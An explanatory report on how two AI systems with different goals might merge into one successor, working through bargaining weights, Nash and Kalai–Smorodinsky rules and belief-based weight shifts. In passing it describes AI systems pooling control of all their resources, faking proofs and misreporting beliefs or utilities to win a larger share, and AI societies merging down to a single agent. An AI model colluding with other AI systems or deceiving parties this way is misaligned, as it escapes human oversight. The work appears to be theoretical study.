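# Setting bargaining weights when AI systems with different goals merge

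## The proposal that two AI systems replace themselves with one

A merger is a proposed form of cooperation in which two AI systems with different goals design a single successor together, give it everything they control and then shut down. They would do this instead of competing or trading with each other indefinitely. The successor would pursue a combined goal, the merged utility function, which most writers take to be a weighted sum of the two systems' own utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. The successor would multiply each system's utility by that system's weight and add the results. Where the two goals compete for the same resources, the weights determine which goal takes priority.

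No AI systems have merged like this. The idea comes from a few people who wrote on mailing lists and forums about how very capable AI systems might deal with one another, and it draws on a much older theory of bargaining between people and firms. Their early proposals included little about how the systems would set the weights.

### Where the idea comes from

The cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) made the proposal in *trade or merge?*, posted on 16 July to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Dai began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation have different interests from its owners.

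Dai suggested that AI systems might be able to merge without the continuing agency costs. Two AIs could create a third that tries to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each original AI would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI has the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what source code an existing AI is running.

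If that is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one agent remained. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves might do something similar. Each would adopt the same combined goal, and a trusted third party would check that everyone had done so. Dai noticed that once only two blocs are left, nobody remains to act as the third party.

Later accounts also credit Tim Freeman, who wrote on the same list. He contributed a way for one AI to prove to another that it runs a certain program. The other AI watches while a replacement is built with that program, and the first AI then hands its resources to the replacement. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai started an SL4 thread called "prove your source code" two days before the merger proposal, and returned to the subject on the forum LessWrong on 31 July 2009 in a post titled "An Alternative Approach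 to AI Cooperation". A commenter on the LessWrong post *freaky fairness* pointed out that proving one's source code and merging need the same technology, and called it "secure joint construction", in which both sides watch the new machine being built before it receives the resources.

*The Hour I First Believed*, a half-joking essay for 1 April by the blogger Scott Alexander (2018), brought the idea to more readers. Alexander called the arrangement a values handshake. In the essay's example, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one that wants thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. War would waste resources, could leave the winner too weak to face a third party, and might tempt the loser into a scorched-earth reprisal. Both AIs may also be able to predict the winner, which would make fighting unnecessary.

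An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks could sign a treaty and take half the universe each. Alexander thought a merger more attractive. If both know that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war between them, they could rewrite themselves as one AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". The merged AI could put each resource to its best use without trade, and no outsider could play one side against the other.

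### Utility, and what two systems can reach together

The meaning of a 60–40 mix depends on the meaning of utility numbers, which carry less information than they seem to. A system that wants steel might be offered all of a stockpile, half of it or none. If "none" is assigned 0 and "all" is assigned 1, the utility of half the steel is the probability p at which the system doesn't care whether it gets half for certain or a lottery that yields all of it with probability p and nothing otherwise. That value is 0.5 for a system that values every tonne equally, and might be 0.7 for one that cares most about the first few tonnes.

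The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Rescaling the numbers so that the worst outcome is 5 and the best is 105 would describe the same system, because its choices, including those between lotteries, would stay the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise put the zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes, and neither is more correct. So anyone may add a constant to a system's utility numbers, or multiply them by a positive constant, and they will still describe the same system.

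This freedom to rescale is harmless for a single system but is a problem for two, because their preferences don't determine whether a utility of 0.7 for one is more or less than a utility of 0.5 for the other. A weight also has no meaning until the scale of the utilities it multiplies is fixed, since doubling a system's utilities and halving its weight leaves the merged utility function unchanged.

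The other concepts come from bargaining theory, and a small example illustrates them. One system wants paperclips, another wants staples, and there are 100 tonnes of steel. Each system gets one unit of utility for every tonne that goes to its product.

The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that the two systems could reach together. It includes a split of 70 and 30, a split of 100 and 0, and a wasteful outcome in which each gets 40 tonnes and the remaining 20 rust. It also includes lotteries. If the two toss a fair coin for the whole stockpile, each has an expected utility of 50.

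The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where neither system can gain unless the other loses. Here it consists of all the pairs that add up to 100. The pair (40, 40) is off the frontier, because (50, 50) is better for both.

The disagreement point, written d, is the pair of utilities the systems get if they reach no agreement. Suppose that without a deal, each system spends steel on guarding its pile from the other, and they end up with 30 tonnes of paperclips and 20 tonnes of staples. Then d is (30, 20), and neither system will sign a deal that leaves it with less than it would get without one. If they settle on (60, 40), the paperclip system gains 30 and the staple system gains 20.

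### Why a weighted sum, and where it fails

The usual reason for giving the successor a weighted sum of the two systems' utility functions is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If the two systems and the successor all maximize expected utility, and the successor shares every preference the two systems agree on, then its utility function must be such a sum, plus a constant.

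Less than two months after proposing mergers, Dai found a case in which the weighted sum fails. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) again considers a paperclip AI and a staple AI, but each now gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but they can easily both fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or converting half the universe each, so they can gain from cooperating.

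A successor that adds the two utility functions will pursue whichever goal has the better chance of success, even if the difference is tiny. The AI whose goal has the smaller chance can predict this and will refuse to merge. According to Dai, it should accept only if its own goal would have close to a 50% chance. But an agent that maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss between two goals to pursuing whichever has the higher expected utility. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to build an AI that is irrational by the standards of ordinary decision theory.

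The two AIs can avoid this problem and keep the successor rational by committing their resources, tossing a coin they both trust, and only then building a successor with the winner's goal. Because the toss happens before the successor exists, the successor never has to prefer a gamble. Dai's objection still counts against the view that choosing the weights is always enough.

If both AIs value their products strictly by number, and any resource makes either product equally well, a successor that counts each paperclip as 0.6 and each thumbtack as 0.4 will make only paperclips. To get Alexander's 60–40 mix, with 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, the AIs would have to agree on that division directly or have goals with diminishing returns. A system's resource share, meaning the fraction of the resources that the successor spends on that system's goal, can therefore be very different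 from its weight.

Dai's other example concerned beliefs. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each try at the lock costs a dollar. The contents are worth 3 units of utility to each AI, and the dollar would otherwise buy 2. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their combinations differ. Separately, each would try its guess and expect a return of 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 0.45, expect a return of 1.35 and leave the safe shut. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge. Classical bargaining theory avoids this problem by assuming that the two sides agree on the probabilities and differ only in what they want.

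A larger simplification is the theory's assumption that each agent has an explicit utility function that someone could read off and multiply by a weight. Present neural networks have no such function.

### Bargaining and enforcement

To merge, two systems have to choose an outcome from the Pareto frontier (bargaining) and make sure that neither cheats on it (enforcement).

Most of the early discussion was about enforcement. Building the successor jointly addresses the worry that it might secretly serve one side, but one system could still hand over its resources before the other does and be betrayed. The LessWrong threads propose programming the successor to carry out the cooperative plan only when both systems have transferred their resources. If only one has, the successor behaves exactly as that system would have, so neither loses by going first.

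Sceptics replied that a sufficiently advanced system could fake any proof it offered, and that experienced negotiators expect some new form of cheating in every deal. It is still an open engineering question whether two systems that distrust each other could supervise a construction site together.

Dai's proposal removed the need for courts, but even perfect enforcement would leave the two AIs to bargain over how much weight their successor gives each one's goals. A monitored construction site can produce a successor that favours one side nine to one as reliably as an even-handed one. Participants in the LessWrong discussions came to regard bargaining as harder than enforcement. They had tried several times to find a fair way of choosing among Pareto-optimal outcomes and failed, and they had the most trouble distinguishing bargaining from extortion. This report is about bargaining, on the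 assumption that enforcement works.

### System A and System B

Suppose two systems must divide a fixed stock of resources. A fraction x goes to System A's goal and the remaining 1 − x to System B's. System A's utility is x, so it values every unit equally. System B's utility is √(1 − x), so each additional unit is worth less to it than the one before. A quarter of the resources gives B half of its maximum utility, so B would be indifferent between a certain quarter and a coin toss for everything. A would need at least half the resources to give up the same coin toss. If they make no deal, both get 0, so the disagreement point d is (0, 0).

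| Share of resources to A (x) | Share to B (1 − x) | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row of the table lies on the Pareto frontier, which is a curve that bulges outward. Leaving resources unused gives a point inside the curve, and so does a fair coin toss for the whole stock. The toss gives each system an expected utility of 0.5, which is no better for A than an equal split and much worse for B. Because the frontier is curved, this pair of systems avoids the problem in Dai's paperclips and staples example. A weighted sum can select a compromise, and the slope of the curve at the agreed point determines the ratio of the weights.

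Equal weights are not a neutral starting point, because the result depends on how each system's utility is scaled. If A's utility is x, the share of resources that goes to its goal, and B's is √(1 − x), a successor that weights them equally maximizes x + √(1 − x). It sets x at 0.75, so A's goal gets three quarters of the resources. B's utility could also be written as 2√(1 − x), which describes exactly the same preferences. The successor would then maximize x + 2√(1 − x) and set x at 0, so B's goal would get everything.

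The systems therefore need another basis for choosing a point on the curve. B might argue for an equal split of the resources. A might argue for equal gains in utility on the scales in the table, which would give A's goal about 62% of the resources and B's about 38%. Either might instead point out what it could do to the other if the talks failed. The weights could be set by an idea of fairness that both systems accept, or by power.

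## How an agreed outcome becomes a set of weights

System A and System B can bargain over outcomes and work out the weights afterwards. Suppose they agree to spend two thirds of the resources on A's goal and one third on B's, the split that the Nash solution, the best-known bargaining rule, would pick for them. They then need weights that make the merged utility function reach its maximum at that split. Such weights exist for every point on the Pareto frontier if the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible outcomes stays inside the set. Allowing lotteries makes the set convex, because a lottery between two outcomes can reach any point on the line between them.

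### Reading the weights off the frontier

On a graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, the agreed outcome is a point. Every outcome that both systems would prefer lies above it and to its right. No feasible outcome lies in that region, because the agreed outcome is on the frontier. The feasible set and the region of improvements are both convex and don't overlap, so by the separating hyperplane theorem some straight line separates them. The line passes through the agreed outcome, because both regions touch that point. It can't slope upward, because it would then cut into the region of improvements.

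An arrow at right angles to this line, pointing away from the feasible set, gives the weights. Its horizontal length is A's weight and its vertical length is B's. All outcomes on the line have the same weighted sum, and only outcomes beyond it have a higher one. No feasible outcome lies beyond the line, so none has a higher weighted sum than the agreed outcome. Only the ratio of the two weights affects what the successor does, so the systems can scale them to add up to 1. A proof for any number of utility functions appears in *Proof of fungibility theorem*, the appendix to a LessWrong post.

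In the running example, A's utility is x and B's is √(1 − x), so every point on the frontier satisfies u_A + u_B² = 1. The components of the perpendicular to this curve are the rates at which u_A + u_B² grows with each utility, which are 1 for A and 2u_B for B. At x = 2/3, B's utility is about 0.577, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1.155. Scaled to add up to 1, they are 0.464 for A and 0.536 for B.

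A successor with these weights maximizes 0.464x + 0.536√(1 − x). It moves resources to A's goal until the next small transfer would lose as much weighted utility as it adds, which happens at x = 2/3. Near this point, a small gain in A's utility reduces B's utility by 0.866 times as much, and 0.866 is also the ratio of 0.464 to 0.536. *A fungibility theorem*, the post that the proof accompanies, treats this ratio as an exchange rate between values.

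| A's resource share | A's utility | B's utility | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 or less | 0.667 or more |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.385 | 0.615 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.414 | 0.586 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.464 | 0.536 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.833 | 0.167 |

A gets two thirds of the resources although it has the smaller weight. Its share doesn't rise in proportion to its weight. A gets nothing until its weight passes one third, and it gets three quarters when the weights are equal at one half each. B's utility rises steeply when B has very little, so even a small weight secures it some resources.

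The weights depend on the arbitrary scale chosen for each utility function, so 0.464 and 0.536 do not show that the deal favours B. If B's utility were written as 2√(1 − x) instead, the same split would need weights of 0.634 for A and 0.366 for B. When the parties bargain over outcomes, a change of scale changes the weights, but the successor still divides the resources two to one. This holds only if the rule that picks the outcome does not depend on the scales, and some rules do.

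A deal isn't necessarily reasonable just because it has a set of weights, since every point on the Pareto frontier has one. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) pointed out that a machine that serves one party and disregards the other is also Pareto optimal, though two nations would be unlikely to agree to build it.

### When the frontier is straight

If both systems value resources linearly, the weights don't identify the agreed split. For example, if B's utility is 1 − x instead of √(1 − x), the frontier is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The perpendicular has the same direction everywhere on that line, so every split gives the same weights, 0.5 and 0.5.

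A successor with those weights gives every split the same score, so it has no reason to choose the agreed two thirds over any other split. Any small difference in cost could lead it to put everything into one goal. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it puts everything into A's goal, just as the 60–40 weights led to an all-or-nothing result with paperclips and thumbtacks.

One proposed fix is a lottery, in which the systems bargain over a probability distribution on pairs of weights, draw one pair and build the successor with it. To carry out the two-thirds deal, the draw could give A the larger weight with probability 2/3 and B the larger weight with probability 1/3. A's expected utility is then 2/3 and B's is 1/3, the same as under a guaranteed split. The coin toss that saved the merger in Dai's paperclips and staples example is a special case, with even odds and all the weight going to the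 winner.

Two systems that really are linear should find the lottery as good as the split. But the lottery leaves one of them with nothing, and the loser would then do better to break the agreement if it still could. So here too, both have to hand over their resources before the draw.

Critch suggested changing the utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves. For example, the systems could subtract from each one's utility 1% of the square of its resource share. The successor would then choose x = 2/3 if A's weight were about 0.5017. This works in theory, but the weight must be set very precisely, because a weight below about 0.495 would give A's goal nothing and one above about 0.505 would give it everything. A small error in measuring either utility function would have the same effect as a small error in the weight.

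The systems could also write resource shares into the deal instead of weights. Two thirds of the stock would go to A's goal whatever else happened. If the frontier is straight and the resources are all alike, the systems lose nothing by doing this and avoid the gamble.

Fixed shares do worse than weights when the future is uncertain and the systems differ in their attitude to risk. The original System B's utility is the square root of the amount it gets. If the stock is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 units, a rule giving A two-thirds of it yields an average utility of 0.667 for A and 0.558 for B. A successor with weights of 0.464 and 0.536 would instead give B's goal a third of a unit in both cases and spend the rest on A's. A's average utility is still 0.667, and B's is 0.577 for certain. The weights make A, which is indifferent to risk, insure B, which is averse to it. The systems could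 write such a clause themselves, but they would need one for every contingency, whereas the weights also cover cases that nobody listed.

### Corners

Shares can also waste resources that suit one goal better than the other. Suppose the paperclip and staple systems have 50 tonnes of soft steel and 50 of hard steel. A tonne of soft steel makes two units of paperclips or one of staples, and a tonne of hard steel makes one unit of paperclips or two of staples. If each system takes half of each kind, both get 75 units. If all the soft steel goes to paperclips and all the hard steel to staples, both get 100.

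That outcome is at a corner of the frontier, where two straight edges meet. Many lines can touch the feasible set at a corner without cutting into it, and each has a different perpendicular. Here, any weight for paperclips between one third and two thirds leads the successor to the same division, so the agreed outcome doesn't determine a unique set of weights.

The choice among weights that fit the original deal can still matter later. Suppose the successor finds a third kind of steel that suits both products equally well. It would make only staples from this steel if the paperclip weight were 0.35, but only paperclips if the weight were 0.65. Both weights fit the deal, so an agreement only on how to divide the known steel would not determine how the new steel is used.

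Reaching a point partway along an edge again takes a lottery. To get 125 units of paperclips and 50 of staples, the systems could toss a fair coin between a paperclip weight just above two thirds, which gives 150 and 0 units, and one just below it, which gives 100 and 100. Critch also noted that weights that single out a whole edge may allow outcomes that one party would reject because it could do better with no deal. Those weights therefore have to come with an instruction about which part of the edge to aim for.

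### When the systems hold different beliefs

So far both systems have used the same probabilities, but in Dai's example of the alien safe they didn't. A successor that averaged their beliefs would not try to open the safe, though each AI would have tried alone. Critch worked out that in such cases a Pareto-optimal successor has to estimate A's expected utility with A's probabilities and B's with B's, then maximize the weighted sum of the two estimates. At the safe, it could spend each AI's dollar on trying that AI's combination, and give that AI whatever it unlocked. Each AI would then expect to get as much as it would on its own, so neither would have a reason to refuse the merger.

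The geometric argument still works, with each party's expected utility calculated from its own beliefs, but the weights change as the successor observes the world. At every moment, a party's current weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability its beliefs had given to everything observed so far. If the parties have the same beliefs, these probabilities are always equal and the ratio of the weights never changes. Otherwise, priority moves towards the party whose beliefs predicted events better.

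Suppose a probe is about to report whether a distant moon has ice. The report makes no difference to either system's goal. System A gives ice a probability of 0.6 and System B gives it 0.4. They build a successor that starts with a weight of 0.5 for each system and divides the resources after the report arrives. If there is ice, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or 0.6 and 0.4 when scaled to sum to 1. If there is none, the scaled weights are 0.4 and 0.6.

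| Arrangement | A's weight | A's resource share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deal | 0.464 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Shifting weights, ice | 0.600 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.333 |
| Shifting weights, no ice | 0.400 | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.750 |

A expects 0.6 × 0.889 + 0.4 × 0.438, which is 0.708. B expects 0.4 × 0.333 + 0.6 × 0.750, which is 0.583. Both figures are higher than under the fixed deal because the two systems have in effect made a bet. Each gives up resources in the case it thinks less likely in return for more in the other.

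Both systems gain only because they also renegotiated the starting weights. If they had kept the starting weights of 0.464 and 0.536 and only let them shift, A would have expected 0.611, less than under the fixed deal. Disagreement enlarges the feasible set, so the systems have to bargain over it again.

Critch used an example to prove that fixed weights can't match such an arrangement. A robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get 20 units of utility from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 27 units. With fixed weights, the robot gives everything to Bob if Alice's weight is below one third, everything to Alice if it is above two thirds, and half to each in between, for 20 units each. Even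 at the two thresholds, where the robot could let the colour break the tie, either Alice or Bob expects no more than 20.

This result is relevant to Dai's worry that agents that represent groups may have to be irrational by ordinary standards. Critch's successor behaves exactly like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer that is unsure which party's combination of beliefs and goals is correct. The starting weights act as its prior probabilities, and it updates them by Bayes' rule. Critch acknowledged that combining beliefs and goals in this way is a fiction. Good predictions about ice are no evidence that paperclips are worth having, and the successor favours the better predictor only because both parties would have wanted that bet beforehand.

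The shifts can be severe. In the ice example, two reports in a row that went against A would lower its weight to 0.31, where its goal gets nothing.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind and tested it on a grid representing a frozen lake. The first party wanted it to reach one goal and believed that every move would go as intended. The second party wanted it to reach a different goal and believed that the ice was slippery, so that a move failed 20% of the time. In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for the second party's goal. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, which had a probability of only about 0.17 under the second party's beliefs, and it turned towards the first party's goal. In a slippery world its first move failed, which was impossible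 under the first party's beliefs, so that party's weight immediately dropped to zero.

The researchers also estimated how much reward the losing party expected at each step. In the world without slipping, the estimate for the second party fell sharply only after the agent turned. They worried that a party in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation. The risk is smaller in a merger, where the original systems have handed over their resources and shut down, but it remains serious for companies or states that share an AI system and continue to exist alongside it.

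The result depends on the strong assumption that each party knows what the other believes and still does not want to change its own mind. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes this assumption as critical. If B disagrees about the ice only because it has seen a survey that A hasn't, A should want to see the survey rather than bet. Critch suggested that a party might give up some weight in exchange for such information. Two very capable systems that can show each other their evidence may have few disagreements left to bet on. They might also have reason to lie, since misreporting their beliefs or utilities could win them a larger share.

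The date of the agreement also matters. Commenters on *A fungibility theorem* pointed out that whether a policy looks like an improvement depends on one's beliefs at the time, and that it isn't clear whether current or earlier beliefs should count. Critch's successor AI uses the beliefs the parties had when they signed.

Some economists reject the bet. Both systems in the ice example prefer it, but for incompatible reasons, since they disagree about the chance of ice. An outsider who put that chance at 50% would expect the bet to give A 0.663 and B 0.542, less than each would get from the fixed deal. Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues proposed in 2004 that a unanimous preference should bind a group only where its members agree about the probabilities. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) recounts that this weaker condition makes the group's belief a weighted combination of its members'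 beliefs, which brings back averaging.

Averaging may suit a government that decides for citizens who can't opt out. It suits a voluntary merger less well, because each system uses its own beliefs to decide whether to join, and both can expect an averaging successor to be worse than no merger, as in the safe example.

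## Rules for choosing the outcome: Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and others

Weights can be derived from an agreed outcome, but every point on the Pareto frontier corresponds to some set of weights, so the two systems still need a way to choose a point. A bargaining solution is a rule that, given a set of feasible outcomes and a disagreement point, picks one of those outcomes. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that such a rule can be read as a prediction of what bargainers will agree on or as the recommendation a good arbitrator would make. John Nash, who founded this branch of game theory, meant his rule as a prediction.

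The calculations below assume that System A and System B hold the same beliefs and that both get 0 if they make no deal.

### Nash's rule

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set out conditions that any reasonable agreement between two rational parties should meet, and showed that only one rule meets them. Later economists state the conditions as four axioms.

- Pareto optimality: the chosen outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
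- Scale invariance: multiplying a system's utility numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the chosen outcome unchanged. Nash built this into his definition of utility.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set and the disagreement point look the same after the two systems swap places, both systems get the same utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice doesn't change.

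The rule that satisfies all four is to choose the outcome with the largest product of gains. In the running example, A gains x and B gains √(1 − x). An equal split of the resources gives a product of 0.354, and a split with three quarters for A's goal gives 0.375. The largest product, 0.385, comes when A's goal gets two thirds. Doubling B's utility numbers would double every product, so the same split would still have the largest one.

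Nash's proof starts by rescaling the utilities. If A's utility is measured in units of 0.667 and B's in units of 0.577, the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1). In these units, no feasible outcome has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1, so (1, 1) would not have the largest product. The feasible set therefore fits inside the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

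Suppose the systems could reach every point in that triangle. Swapping the two systems leaves the triangle unchanged, so by symmetry they get equal utilities. By Pareto optimality those utilities add up to 2, so the outcome must be (1, 1). The real feasible set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives (1, 1) is chosen there too. By scale invariance, the same outcome is chosen in the original units, where it is the two-thirds split.

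The product also determines the weights. Suppose the successor moves a small amount of resources from B's goal to A's, which raises A's utility by a and lowers B's by b. The product of gains rises by a times B's gain and falls by b times A's gain. At the maximum these changes cancel, so b/a equals B's gain divided by A's gain. A weighted sum is at its maximum when A's weight times a equals B's weight times b, so A's weight divided by B's weight also equals b/a. Each system's weight is therefore inversely proportional to its own gain.

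That is 1/0.667 = 1.5 for A and 1/0.577 = 1.732 for B. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.464 and 0.536, the same as those calculated from the slope of the frontier.

Nash illustrated the rule with a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine objects in total and value them differently. In his solution, Bill keeps his box but gives Jack his book, whip, ball and bat in exchange for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, so the formula weights Bill and Jack in the ratio 5 to 12. A successor with those weights would allocate each object the same way. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so it goes to Jack because 5 × 2 is less than 12 × 1. The box is worth 4 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so Bill keeps it because 5 × 4 is more than 12 × 1.

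When both parties value a common resource such as money linearly, Nash's rule splits the surplus equally. The paperclip and staple systems dividing 100 tonnes of steel would get 30 and 20 tonnes without a deal. The rule gives each 25 tonnes more, so they end up with 55 and 45.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Economists have argued most about the independence axiom. Nash defended it by arguing that if two people agree on a fair outcome from a large set, they should be willing to rule out in advance some of the outcomes they weren't going to choose. Critics object that outcomes nobody chooses can still show how much each side could have hoped for.

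Suppose two systems can reach utilities of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), and any lottery between them. Nash's rule picks (75, 75). Then they discover a process that also makes (100, 70) possible. For any utility the first system gets, the second can now get at least as much as before. But the product of the utilities is 7,000 at (100, 70), compared with 5,625 at (75, 75), and no lottery does better. The new option therefore moves Nash's choice to (100, 70), and the second system loses 5 units.

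Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the independence axiom with a monotonicity requirement. In the version in *An Impossibility Result*, neither system may end up with less when the feasible set grows and each system's best attainable outcome stays the same. Their rule first finds the most each system could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. It then picks the point on the frontier where both systems get the same fraction of their own maximum gain.

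In the example, each system's best attainable gain is 100 both before and after the discovery. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (75, 75) before the discovery and about (76.9, 76.9) after it, so both systems benefit from the new process. They can reach the second outcome with a lottery that yields (100, 70) about 77% of the time and (0, 100) otherwise.

In the running example, A and B could each gain at most 1. Giving both the same fraction of their maximum gain requires x = √(1 − x), so x = 0.618 and each system gains 0.618. The perpendicular to the frontier at that point gives weights of 0.447 for A and 0.553 for B.

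The proof starts with the smallest convex set that contains (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.618, 0.618). This kite-shaped set is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require the outcome (0.618, 0.618). The real feasible set contains the kite and has the same best attainable gain for each system, so by monotonicity neither system may get less than 0.618. The only feasible outcome that gives both systems at least that much is (0.618, 0.618).

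A drawback of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that removing options nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose A's goal can use at most 70% of the resources. Nash's rule still picks the two-thirds split, which remains available. But A's best attainable gain has dropped to 0.7, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives A's goal only 49.7% of the resources instead of 61.8%. If System B knew that the talks would follow the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, it would have a reason to impose such a limit beforehand. Under Nash's rule, a limit would help B only if it were below two thirds, which would rule out the agreed outcome.

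### Adding utilities or equalizing gains

Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule don't depend on how each system's utility is scaled. Two simpler rules, the egalitarian and the utilitarian, need a common scale for comparing the two systems' utilities. The egalitarian rule, from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), gives both systems the same gain in utility. The utilitarian rule picks the outcome with the largest sum of utilities, as a successor with equal weights does.

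On the scales used so far, where each system's utility runs from 0 to 1, the four rules give these results.

| Rule | A's resource share | A's utility | B's utility | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.464 | 0.536 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.447 | 0.553 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.447 | 0.553 |
| Utilitarian | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

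The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules agree here only because both systems have a best attainable gain of 1. Nash's answer lies between 0.618 and 0.75, in line with a general result. As Rachmilevitch recounts, Cao showed in 1982 that the Nash point always lies between the Kalai–Smorodinsky point and the utilitarian point, provided the utilitarian rule uses scales that run from each system's worst case to its best.

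The next table shows A's resource share after doubling B's utility numbers and after imposing the 70% limit on what A's goal can use.

| Rule | Original example | B's utility written as 2√(1 − x) | A's goal limited to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.497 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 | 0.618 |
| Utilitarian | 0.750 | 0 | 0.700 |

Doubling B's numbers helps B under the utilitarian rule but cuts its share by more than half under the egalitarian one. A system that could choose its own units would therefore want large numbers under the utilitarian rule and small numbers under the egalitarian one. *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) illustrates this with two *Sesame Street* characters. A utilitarian would give almost everything to a Cookie Monster who gets enormous utility from each cookie, while an egalitarian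 would give almost everything to an Oscar the Grouch whose utility barely rises whatever happens.

Garrabrant's resolution is that there is always some pair of scales on which the adding and equalizing rules pick the same outcome, which is Nash's. The rescaling in Nash's proof produces such a pair. In those units the two-thirds split is (1, 1), which has equal gains and the largest sum. Matveenko, in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights*, credits the link to Lloyd Shapley, who introduced weights on individual utilities for this purpose in 1969. For two systems that can't compare their utilities, this is a reason to see Nash's rule as a compromise between adding and equalizing. It doesn't show that the scales are the right ones, because they are chosen to fit the outcome.

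If the scales were comparable, the egalitarian rule would have an advantage over all the others, because neither system could lose from any expansion of the feasible set. But the rule can be wasteful. If A's goal could use at most half the resources, strictly equal gains would hold B to 0.5, although B could have 0.71 without reducing A's gain.

A more serious defect of the utilitarian rule for a voluntary merger is that it ignores the disagreement point. If B could get 0.6 on its own, equal weights would still give it 0.5, and B would refuse. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives this as the reason economists don't usually count the rule as a bargaining solution. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, constructed a case in which two players get 0 each if they act alone. After he scaled their utilities to have the same variance, the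 outcome with the largest sum gave them −1 and 3. No outcome gave the losing player more than 0, so it had nothing to gain from a deal, and a rule that respected the disagreement point would have left both players acting alone.

### Which axioms would a self-interested system accept?

Economists can defend an axiom because it seems fair or because real negotiations tend to satisfy it. A system that cares only about its own goal would accept an axiom only if doing so serves that goal better than holding out for something else.

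Pareto optimality is an easy requirement to accept, since wasted gains help neither system. Describing the feasible set is harder. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* considers Alice and Bob, who are dividing tokens that Bob values more than Alice does. If they bargain over the tokens alone, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give each of them a share. Both could do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice. Two merging AIs would have to put everything they control into the same negotiation, because bargaining over each resource separately would miss trades like this one.

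Scale invariance is attractive to any system that doesn't trust the other side to report its utilities honestly. Without it, each system would have a reason to lie about its units of utility, and neither could check the other, because preferences don't determine those units. The axiom also rules out any appeal to how strongly a system wants something, beyond what shows in its choices between lotteries. That would trouble an impartial judge, who might want to help whichever side has more at stake, but a self-interested system loses nothing by ignoring how intensely its rival cares.

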